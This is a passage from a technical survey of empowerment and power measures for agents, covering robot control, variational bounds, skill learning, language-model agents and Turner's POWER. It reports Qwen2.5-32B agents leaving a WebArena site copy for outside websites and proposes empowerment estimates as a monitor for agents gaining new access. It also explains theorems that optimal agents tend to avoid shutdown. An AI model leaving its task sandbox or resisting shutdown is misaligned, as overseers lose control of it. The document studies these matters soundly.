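Robot controllers based on the linear-Gaussian method have usually calculated empowerment from trial actions that are centred on doing nothing and used only for this calculation. The controller then finds the direction in which empowerment increases and moves the robot that way. Finding this direction requires second derivatives of the robot's dynamics.

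*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) merges the two by centring the trial actions on a plan the robot might carry out. The controller generates many candidate plans, uses water-filling to calculate the capacity around each, and shifts towards the plans with the highest values. It executes the first action of the resulting plan, then repeats the process from the new state. The method needs only first derivatives. The robot now acts on the plan at the centre of the trial actions, but the random spread around that plan is still used only in the calculation.

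The controller was tested on pendulums that start out hanging down. The task reward was as uninformative as possible, with 1 for being within 0.1 radians of upright and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the controller never learned to swing any of the pendulums up. With one of the four planning methods tested, empowerment alone kept a single pendulum upright 59% of the time after the initial swing, and a pendulum on a cart 76% of the time. Combining empowerment with the reward raised these figures to 100% and 99%. On the double pendulum, which was harder, the combination achieved 46% with the same planning method, 86% with another, and 0% with the other two.

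This is good evidence that empowerment can guide a search when the reward gives almost no guidance. It is weaker evidence that the computed empowerment values are accurate, because the controller has all the weaknesses of the linear approximation. Chung and colleagues also report that performance depends heavily on the horizon, that a longer horizon doesn't reliably help, and that the method needs many simulated runs.

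### Guessing the action from the result

Mutual information can also be calculated backwards, from results to actions: $I(A;O) = H(A) - H(A \mid O)$. The first term is easy to compute, since the programmer knows the probabilities of the actions. The second depends on $p(a \mid o)$, the true probability of each action given the result. These probabilities are unknown in a large world, but a neural network can learn to estimate them. The network receives the result and is trained to give high probability to the action the agent took.

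Let $q(a \mid o)$ be the network's guess. Since $\log p(a \mid o)$ equals $\log q(a \mid o)$ plus the logarithm of the ratio $p/q$, averaging gives

$$I(A;O) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid o) - \log_2 p(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

The last term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guesses are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives a *lower bound*:

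$$I(A;O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid o) - \log_2 p(a)\big]$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in the early 2000s. It is called *variational* because the program varies $q$ to make the bound as high as it can.

The doors that lead to the intended room 70% of the time, with a true value of 0.643 bits, show how the bound behaves. On seeing which room the person is in, the network gives some probability to the matching door and splits the rest evenly:

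| Probability given to the matching door | Lower bound (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 25% (no training) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 70% (correct) | 0.64 |
| 97% (overconfident) | −0.02 |

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied the bound to empowerment because the computation required by Blahut-Arimoto grows exponentially, making it unsuitable for modern machine learning. The paper combined the bound with convolutional networks, which process images, so that the calculation could start from raw pixels.

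The method needs examples of actions and their results, but no table of probabilities. One could instead train a network to predict the result from the action, but Belikov (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that guessing the action from the result is usually much easier. On a grid, for example, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, while an agent in the middle could move to any of four neighbours.

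As Belikov also shows, the estimate can fall short of empowerment because the network may predict badly. Even a perfect network measures only the information produced by the agent's current way of choosing actions, and another way might produce more. If the library-goer takes the same door every day, the bound can't rise above zero however good the network is.

A lower bound therefore supports only limited conclusions. A bound of 1.5 bits means that the agent's empowerment is at least 1.5 bits, apart from sampling error. The agent may still have plenty of control when the bound is only 0.1 bits, because the network or the agent's behaviour may have failed to reveal it. Comparing bounds is also risky, since a place with a bound of 1.2 bits could have less empowerment than a place with a bound of 0.8 bits. When the bound rises during training, the network may have improved while the agent's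 options stayed the same.

In AI safety, a lower bound could establish that a person still has at least a certain amount of control, but establishing that an AI system has no more than a certain amount would require an upper bound, which this method doesn't provide.

### Learning skills

Skill-learning methods use the same bound, but the network predicts which skill the agent is following instead of which action it took. In DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2019), the agent draws one of $K$ skills at random. Its reward is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $z$ is the skill and $s$ is a state it reaches. The reward is high when the skill is easy to predict from the state, so the skills come to reach different states during training.

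The resulting number estimates effective empowerment, the influence that the learned skills actually exert. Ji and colleagues describe a set of skills as a probe of the starting state. If the skills lead to clearly different futures, the potential empowerment there must be high. If they don't, it may still be high, because training may have failed to find skills that do. They also prove that drawing the skills with equal probability loses no generality, since an agent can make a behaviour more likely by giving it several labels.

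The number of skills limits the score. With 50 skills it can't exceed $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$ bits, however many futures are available. In continuous worlds without noise, two skills also count as perfectly distinct if their paths never meet, even when the paths are very close together, so almost any set of skills can reach the maximum. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and adds a little noise to the actions so that the distance between paths affects the score.

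### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and acts by writing text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the effective empowerment of such agents from records of what they read and did. Simple counting doesn't work because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states.

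Their method, EELMA, estimates how much information a single action gives about an observation some random number of steps later, beyond what the current observation already gives. It first converts the text into lists of numbers. It then learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that also contains observations from other records. Researchers call this *contrastive* learning. One score $f$ uses only the current observation $o$, and another score $g$ uses $o$ together with the action $a$. After training, for a later observation $o_*$,

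$$g(o,a,o_*) \approx \log\frac{P(o_* \mid o,a)}{P(o_*)} + C_1(o,a), \qquad f(o,o_*) \approx \log\frac{P(o_* \mid o)}{P(o_*)} + C_2(o)$$

Subtracting $f$ from $g$ cancels $P(o_*)$ and leaves the logarithm of $P(o_* \mid o,a)/P(o_* \mid o)$, which measures how much the action changed the probability of what came later. EELMA's estimate is the average of this logarithm over all the records. The leftover terms $C_1$ and $C_2$ vanish with perfect training and unlimited batches, but in practice they may not cancel. Each of the two training objectives gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

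Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text games where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. One was a 5 × 5 grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks. EELMA's estimates agreed well with the directly calculated values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Its advantage over counting was clearest after a language model had reworded the observations. EELMA's typical error was then 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting.

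In the same games, agents that could not reason step by step before acting had much less influence. Their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a smaller grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. The researchers also used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate the maximum possible influence. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further behind that maximum, and so did their rewards.

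The harder test was WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment estimates of the four models on all four sites, from 0.46 bits on a shop's administration pages to 0.71 on a copy of Reddit. Estimates rose with task performance on three of the sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but had no clear relationship with it on the fourth, a shop. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents already had all the influence they needed there, and that their ability to reason about prices limited their performance.

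Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few points. Simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, had correlations no higher than 0.16. The performance measure also scores slow successes lower. On the Reddit copy, OpenAI's o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps, and its estimated empowerment was 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

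Some high estimates had little to do with competence. About 40% of the runs by Qwen2.5-32B left the Reddit copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave the model a wide range of later observations and a fairly high estimate, even though it did badly at the tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and the models that performed better scored higher. In the retail version, where they passed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, and each command produced its own error message. This influence was real in a sense, since different actions led to different text, but it was useless for the task.

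One experiment tested whether the estimates could flag important moments. The researchers removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is an estimation error, but the gap was clear. Most of the evidence came from the passwords, since the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant. The results suggest that EELMA could help detect when an agent gains access to new resources, without anyone listing those resources in advance.

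The method needs few enough resources for this kind of monitoring. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and for WebArena, estimation added about 5% to the cost of collecting the records.

EELMA measures how an agent has behaved, so it can miss options that the agent never uses. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues published a method that estimates potential empowerment from existing records, but for simulated robots rather than language models. It learns a set of 50 skills and predicts where each would lead by combining single recorded steps. It then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, without running any of them. Its estimate of potential empowerment is the effective empowerment of the final skills.

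In a maze, the estimates peaked at the junctions between corridors, dropped in the dead ends, and collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the robot to a random place. Garg and colleagues adapted four earlier estimators to the same kind of data, but none produced a comparable map. A contrastive estimator picked up the broad pattern with a lot of noise, and a skill-learning one gave nearly every position the maximum score. The researchers could judge the maps only by whether they looked sensible, because calculating true empowerment over all possible policies is intractable in these environments.

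## What does a high empowerment score say about an agent?

In 2013, Salge and colleagues proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which is that an agent seeking empowerment will behave in ways that are useful for many goals, even though empowerment itself contains no goal. The hypothesis generalises the point about the corkscrew to the claim that an agent that keeps its options open is better prepared for whatever task comes next.

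The evidence at the time came from simulations such as pole balancing and the 2005 maze, where cells with high empowerment tended to be close to all the others. Tom Anthony and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a box-pushing world and in random networks, but it broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody knew in general when the pattern would hold. They also wrote that the hypothesis fails when a task requires the agent to reach a state with low empowerment, such as a dead end, because an agent that seeks empowerment won't go there.

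In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved a limited version of the hypothesis and found counterexamples to broader ones.

### Central positions

From a given starting state, each policy determines how likely the agent is to be in each state at a random later moment. Call this set of probabilities the policy's *future*. Suppose a forecaster has to give a single set of probabilities, $q$, for where the agent will be, without knowing which policy it will follow. If the true future is $p$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures in bits how far off the forecast is. Ji and colleagues show that

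$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ is the set of all futures the agent can produce from $s_0$. Potential empowerment, the influence the agent could exert, is therefore the worst-case error of the best possible forecast. For a single step in the four-door room, the best forecast gives each room a probability of one quarter. Whichever door the person takes, the error is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as the empowerment.

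In geometric terms, the best forecast is the centre of the reachable futures, and empowerment is the distance from that centre to the farthest of them. The proof uses the fact that the mutual information between skill and later state equals the average divergence of the skills' futures from their mixture. If some reachable future were farther from the mixture than average, the agent could raise its score by choosing the skill that leads to it more often, just as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm shifts probability towards distinctive actions. At the maximum, therefore, the futures of all the skills in use are equally far from the mixture, and no reachable future is farther away. Any forecast other than this mixture would have a larger average error over the same skills, and so a larger worst-case error.

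The equation applies a standard result about channel capacity to futures. It makes the word "central" precise, but this centre is a centre of probabilities and may be far from the middle of a map. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a small grid, and a key at the top gave access to areas that were otherwise closed. When its reward was potential empowerment, the agent fetched the key before moving to the middle of the grid. The middle square had a lower score without the key.

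Ji and colleagues also relate empowerment to the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a given state. Someone who picks a door at random each time needs four attempts on average to reach the library, while someone who takes the library door needs one. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1 = 2$ bits. The same relation holds in any finite world, because the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success, and mutual information is calculated from ratios of these chances. Potential empowerment is the largest average reduction in attempts, on this scale, that an agent can achieve by committing to a skill.

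This helps explain why doorways score highly. When the researchers divided an 8 × 8 grid with walls that had narrow openings, the highest long-horizon scores moved from the centre of the grid to the openings. An agent in an opening can quickly reach very different regions if it commits to one of them. With a short horizon, the middle of each side also scored well.

### Adapting to a new reward

Reaching varied futures isn't the same as doing well at a task. To connect the two, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned a set of skills without knowing what they will be for. Each state then gets a random reward, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The agent sees the rewards and uses the skill with the highest average reward. Its adaptation score $J(s_0)$ is the average result over all possible draws, which is close to defining power as average attainable reward.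 In a world with finitely many states,

$$J(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

where $Z$ is the skill and $S_+$ the later state. The formula measures information in natural units, so each bit guarantees about 0.34 units of reward. In the simplest version, every state's reward has the same variance, equal to the number of states.

The proof considers an agent that, once it knows the rewards, can either follow one particular skill or draw a skill at random. Averaged over all possible rewards, both options earn zero. For any given set of rewards, though, one usually earns more than the other, and an agent that can choose the better one gains half the average gap between them. The gap tends to be large when the particular skill's future is very different from the average future across skills. Mutual information can be high only if the skills' futures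 differ from that average, so high mutual information guarantees a gain from choosing.

The guarantee is often far below the true value. If we count only the four destinations in the four-door room, 2 bits guarantee a score of 0.69, but the person would average 2.06. In the paper's simulations, the guarantee moved closer to the true value as actions became more reliable and further from it as the number of destinations grew.

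A lower bound also doesn't show which of two states is better. Suppose one agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty, while another can aim for any of three rooms and gets there 80% of the time, otherwise landing in one of the other two with equal probability. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But if each room's reward is drawn independently from the same standard bell curve and each agent aims for its best room, the first agent averages 0.56 and the second averages 0.59. Having a third room to choose from more than makes up for sometimes landing in the wrong one. Ji and colleagues make the same point with a success rate of about 77%, but their example works only because they scale the rewards to the number of rooms, which gives the three-room agent larger ones. The example with an 80% success rate works without that scaling.

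The guarantee disappears in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. A robot arm that can place a pin at any of 1,024 distinguishable points within a circle one millimetre wide has 10 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes gradually with position, all of these points are worth almost the same, so being able to choose between them gains the arm almost nothing. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of distinguishable skills can fit into an arbitrarily small region, so empowerment can be unlimited while the benefit is as close to zero as we like. The theorem for finite worlds avoids this problem because every state's reward is drawn independently, so neighbouring points can have completely different rewards.

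Biased rewards cause a similar failure even in finite worlds. Suppose the reward varies from day to day but is always the same in all four rooms. The person still has 2 bits of empowerment, but their choice of door never affects their reward. In general, the guarantee weakens as the least variable aspect of the rewards varies less, and it can fall to zero however many skills the agent has. An agent that seeks empowerment may also learn to control things that don't affect the reward and neglect others that do.

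Ji and colleagues call their result a partial answer to the 2013 hypothesis, which seems right. High empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt if we know nothing about an agent's goals and the world has a modest number of distinct states. Most practical uses fit these conditions less well, because people care much more about some differences than others and physical space is continuous. When a person or a robot has a high score, we therefore need separate evidence that the outcomes counted in it matter.

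### Influence in both directions

A machine that picked one of the four doors at random every morning, ignoring everything it observed, would have 2 bits of effective empowerment, the influence its behaviour actually exerts. Abel and colleagues argue that a system whose inputs can't affect its outputs probably isn't an agent at all. They therefore pair empowerment with plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions.

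Ordinary directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning of time. To study learning, one may want to ask how much Monday's observations affected Thursday's actions. Abel and colleagues therefore define a *generalised directed information* between any two windows of time:

$$I(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(X_{a:\min(b,i)};\, Y_i \,\big|\, X_{1:a-1},\, Y_{1:i-1}\big)$$

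Each term is the information that the part of $X$ inside its window gives about $Y_i$, beyond what earlier values of $X$ and $Y$ already gave. Suppose the agent observed a storm warning on Sunday that determined both what it read on Monday and what it did on Thursday. Monday's reading would then predict Thursday's actions without having influenced them. The formula doesn't count this as influence because it treats Sunday's observation as already known.

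If $X$ is the agent's actions and $Y$ its observations, the formula gives effective empowerment. Swapping them gives plasticity. Since one party's actions are the other's observations, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In Abel and colleagues' example of a poker game, Bob influences Alice to the extent that her play responds to his. Hadi's report on one of Abel's talks, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, includes Abel's comparison with a jam session. A violinist who dictates everything the band plays isn't influenced by it, and one who only follows has no effect on the music's direction.

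The two quantities limit each other because their sum is the mutual information between the record of actions and the record of observations, which can't exceed the information in either record. Suppose an agent sets a lever up or down at each step and then sees whether a lamp is on or off. Over 100 steps, each record can hold at most 100 bits, so the two quantities can't add up to more than 100 bits.

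| How the lamp works | How the agent sets the lever | Effective empowerment (bits) | Plasticity (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the lever | By tossing a coin | 100 | 0 |
| On or off at random | To match the lamp's last state | 0 | 99 |
| Copies the lever for 50 steps, then random | Coin tosses for 50 steps, then matching | 50 | 49 |

When the lamp copies the lever, the agent observes only what its own actions have already determined. When the agent copies the lamp, its actions add no information to its earlier observations. (The second row has 99 bits rather than 100 because the agent has nothing to copy at the first step.) Abel and colleagues prove that the sum of the two quantities has an upper limit for any agent and environment, as long as both cover the same windows of time. An agent can still alternate between influencing its environment and learning from it. As Abel pointed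 out in the talk, an agent that is low on both quantities can increase either one without reducing the other.

The limit applies to what an agent does, not what it could do. In another of the paper's examples, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and the lever has no effect. The lever's effect increases with each room to the right, and in the last room it fully controls the light. A mouse that stays on the left and responds to the light has high plasticity and no effective empowerment. Over a long enough horizon, its potential empowerment is still high because it could walk to the other end. A high potential score therefore doesn't show that an agent is unresponsive.

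High plasticity needn't be useful either. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding plasticity-maximising behaviour in small worlds. In one world, one bridge led to a room where the agent could move freely, and another led to a room where every action sent it to a random place. The agent headed for the random room, where unpredictable observations gave it more to react to but nothing worth learning. A plasticity score includes responses to noise, just as an empowerment score includes control over trivial outcomes.

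Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment. They acknowledge that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the agent's past actions already determine everything it will see. Oddly, an animal that found its way through a perfectly predictable maze by following signs would therefore have no plasticity, and so would not count as an agent. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since a forgetful agent can still be surprised by a deterministic world.

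If an agent follows a fixed rule that determines each action from its past observations, its actions carry no information beyond those observations, so its effective empowerment is zero. This is a problem for empowerment as a measure of agency. In one of Lucas and Precup's experiments, set in a world with two states and two actions, the plasticity-maximising policy always took one action in one state and the other action in the other. It achieved about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment.

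If the proposed definition refers to effective empowerment, a chess program that never randomises isn't an agent, however well it plays, but a thermostat that occasionally misfires is. If it refers to potential empowerment, both the program and an ordinary thermostat are agents. The framework also doesn't include goals or an internal model of the world. According to Hadi, Abel accepted this and described empowerment and plasticity as parts of an account of agency. The proposal is more convincing when read that way. A high empowerment score doesn't show that an agent notices or learns anything, and plasticity measures at least part of what the score leaves out.

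### What the agent believes

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish two sources for the probabilities used to calculate empowerment. *Objective empowerment* uses the true effects of the agent's actions, while *subjective empowerment* uses the effects the agent believes they have. They say the ideal measure would capture what the agent can actually do given its beliefs and preferences, but they have no working definition of this.

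The experiment used a T-shaped maze with a piece of cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. Either arrangement was equally likely. At each of two steps, a simulated agent could go left, go right or visit a cue that showed where the cheese was. An agent that entered an arm could not leave and kept observing whatever it had found there. The agent followed active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. The agent looked only one step ahead.

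At the start, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. Going left and going right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one option, and visiting the cue is the other. Inside either arm, empowerment is zero because every action has the same result. After visiting the cue, the agent knows which arm has the cheese, so all three actions have different, predictable results and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The agent visits the cue to reduce its uncertainty, so it gains empowerment without seeking it.

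This supports the common-sense idea that knowledge increases control, but the numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. All three actions then lead to different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue can't raise it. They designed the simpler maze for this reason. The result also depends on the horizon. An agent that could plan two steps ahead and react to the cue could guarantee cheese, guarantee a shock or stay at the cue. Its empowerment before it moved, measured by its final observation, would be 1.585 bits.

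Wilson and colleagues also suggest that an agent needs empowerment to gain any information at all. This is true of information the agent has to seek out, such as the cue in the maze, but not of all information, since the mouse at the far left of the corridor learns from every coin toss while controlling nothing. The paper further suggests that AI systems with high empowerment need to be governed through their preferences rather than through external constraints, but a maze with three actions is very weak evidence for that.

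An agent's preferences can also lower its score. An agent that likes cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese, so Wilson and colleagues give it an *actual* empowerment of zero throughout. They compare it to a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but will only shoot. As with the library-goer, this kind of low score can simply mean that the agent has a clear preference.

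The study didn't test false beliefs, because the researchers set the agent's beliefs about its actions to match the truth. Its objective and subjective scores were therefore always equal. The four-door room shows what can happen when beliefs are wrong:

| The truth | What the person believes | Objective (bits) | Subjective (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The labels are shuffled | Every label is correct | 2 | 2 |
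| All four doors open | The library door is bolted, so pushing on it isn't an option | 2 | 1.585 |
| Every door leads to the kitchen | Every label is correct | 0 | 2 |

Accurate beliefs make the two scores match, but the scores also match in the first row, where the person is wrong about every door. A match therefore doesn't show that the person's beliefs are accurate. Until this person works out the pattern, they can't use their 2 bits to reach the room they intend.

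If all the doors lead to the kitchen, a person who believes every label will also discover the mistake by trying them, but this won't give them any control, because every choice still leads to the same room. Someone who wrongly thinks the library door is bolted could use all 2 bits straight away if they pushed on it. This belief may be the hardest to correct, since a person who is sure that a door is bolted has no reason to try it.

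## How can the ability to attain goals be measured?

A person who trusts the shuffled labels in the four-door room has 2 bits of empowerment but never gets into the room they want. Some researchers therefore measure attainment instead of influence. They ask how well an agent would do if it pursued each of many possible goals, then combine the answers into one number. The main reason for the change, given by Heitzig and Potham (2026) in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a key part of power.

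### Average attainable reward

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because they cannot achieve most goals.

In their model, a goal is a *reward function* $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The *optimal value* $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount. Their measure, POWER, averages this over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

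$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

Suppose each of the four rooms has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the person stays in whichever room they enter. With four reliable doors, they can always get the highest of the four rewards, which averages 0.8, so their POWER is 0.8. With one door bolted, their POWER falls to 0.75, and with only one door left it is 0.5. With the unreliable doors from earlier, which lead to the intended room 70% of the time, it is 0.68.

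The main theorems are about what optimal behaviour has in common across goals. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left into a single room, or right into a hall that opens onto three rooms, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. If left is the better choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes right the better choice. Every arrangement of the rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. If the four rewards are all different, three quarters of the arrangements favour right.

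Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same roles. Under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of any reward function then favour the first action as favour the second. The first action also tends to lead to higher POWER. Shutdown is like the room on the left, because it leads to a single final state. In Pac-Man, death leads to one "game over" state while survival keeps thousands of outcomes available, so most reward functions favour staying alive if the agent maximises its average reward.

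These theorems assume a finite world, an agent that sees the whole state, and behaviour that is exactly optimal. They also count all arrangements of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. The tendency also isn't true by definition. In one counterexample, going north can lead to three final states, while going north-east can lead to only two of them. North has more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a detour to the two shared states. With random rewards, north-east is therefore optimal two thirds of the time.

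They prefer POWER to empowerment partly because open-loop empowerment covers only the state after a fixed number of steps, so it can give two agents the same score when only one can choose a stop along the way independently of its destination. They accept that calculating capacity over whole trajectories might solve this, and the closed-loop version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use covers the whole sequence of states.

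A more serious problem is that POWER assumes the agent always finds the best policy. In a lottery, to use Turner and colleagues' example, some policy picks the winning ticket, but that hardly means a person is able to win. An appendix to their paper therefore defines a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In the room with shuffled labels, someone who has worked out the pattern still scores 0.8 on this version. A newcomer scores 0.5 by picking doors at random but only 0.4 by trusting the labels, because the door labeled as leading to the best room always leads somewhere else.

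### From a list of goals to one number

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025; revised 2026) builds this kind of limitation into its measure, *individual power*. The measure is inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's welfare by what they are able to do and be. It is meant for a robot that acts alongside people. The robot uses a list of goals that a person might have. It doesn't try to work out anyone's actual goals, because these change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them.

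A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the library. The person attains the goal by reaching any state in the set. The only requirement on the list is *coverage*, which means that every state belongs to at least one goal. The *goal-attainment capability* of person $h$ for goal $g$ is

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

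where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average is over the next state $s'$, given that the person acts as the robot's model says someone with goal $g$ would act. The robot follows its own policy, and the calculation averages over the goals that other people might have.

We can calculate this by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the door handles jam half the time, the person has three tries, and $\gamma_h = 0.9$. Before the last try, their capability for the library is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Before the second try it is $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.45) \approx 0.65$, and before the first it is about 0.74. Without the discount it would be 0.875, the chance that at least one of the three tries succeeds.

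Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ determines how much reliable goals count compared with unreliable ones. Someone who can choose between $k$ goals and is certain to attain whichever they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits.

Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, or never entering a certain room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow for these by defining a goal as a set of trajectories. They note that the original recursion also works for such goals if each state includes a record of how the agent got there.

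### What the axioms establish

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. Among other things, the axioms require that capability is zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that it stays below 1 until the person attains the goal, because goals can become irrelevant over time. Many formulas satisfy these axioms. The simplest averages the next step's capabilities and multiplies the result by a discount, and Heitzig and Potham call it a pragmatic choice.

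The axioms for individual power are more restrictive. Under the first few, the names of the goals don't matter, more capability for any goal means more power, and a goal with the same capability in two states doesn't affect which state gives more power. Power must then be an increasing function of the sum of $f(C)$ over all goals. Four more axioms determine both functions almost completely.

Adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining must not change their power, so $f(0) = 0$. This rules out averaging over the goals, since adding "stand on the Moon" to the list would lower nearly everyone's measured power.

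Under the *reliability* axiom, power increases when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. In Heitzig and Potham's example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should have more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different outcomes between them, an exponent of 1 gives both people a sum of 2. The first person gets a larger sum only if $f$ curves upwards.

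The next axiom is that delaying everything by one step, which shrinks all capabilities by the same factor, must not change which of two states gives more power. Given the other axioms, only a power function satisfies this axiom, so $f(C)$ must be $C^{\zeta}$ times a constant, with $\zeta$ greater than 1.

The *composition* axiom is the reason the measure uses a logarithm. Suppose a person has four reliable doors and an unrelated light switch. Each goal combines a room with a switch position, so there are eight goals. Under the axiom, the person's power must be the sum of 2 bits for the doors and 1 bit for the switch. In general, the sum over combined goals equals the product of the two separate sums, and only a logarithm turns that product into an addition. Heitzig and Potham had called the logarithm a somewhat arbitrary choice in 2025.

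The axioms don't determine how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly for symmetry. With an exponent of 2 and $k$ possible outcomes, a person scores $\log_2 k$ bits if they fully control the outcome and $-\log_2 k$ if pure chance decides it. This seems a weak reason, because coverage rules out negative scores. The current state always satisfies at least one goal, so the sum is never less than 1.

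### The four-door room again

To compare individual power with empowerment, suppose the person has one try, there is no discount, and the only goals are four separate ones, each to be in a different one of the four rooms. This breaks the coverage rule, since the starting room belongs to no goal, but Heitzig and Potham do the same in their comparison. If each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.7, the person's capability for each goal is 0.7. Their individual power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.7) = 1.485$ bits with an exponent of 1, and $\log_2(4 \times 0.7^2) = 0.971$ bits with an exponent of 2. Their empowerment is 0.643 bits.

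| State of the room | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power, exponent 1 | Individual power, exponent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four doors open | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Library door bolted | 1.585 or 2 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Each door leads to the intended room with probability 0.7 | 0.643 | 1.485 | 0.971 |
| Every handle jams half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every door leads to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
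| Every door leads to a random room | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Labels shuffled, and the person trusts them | 2 | −∞ | −∞ |

Individual power gives more sensible results than empowerment in several rows. Bolting the library door lowers individual power whether or not pushing on the door counts as an action, because "still in the first room" isn't on the list of goals. A person who gets the room they want 70% of the time scores higher than one who succeeds 50% of the time, whereas empowerment ranks them the other way round.

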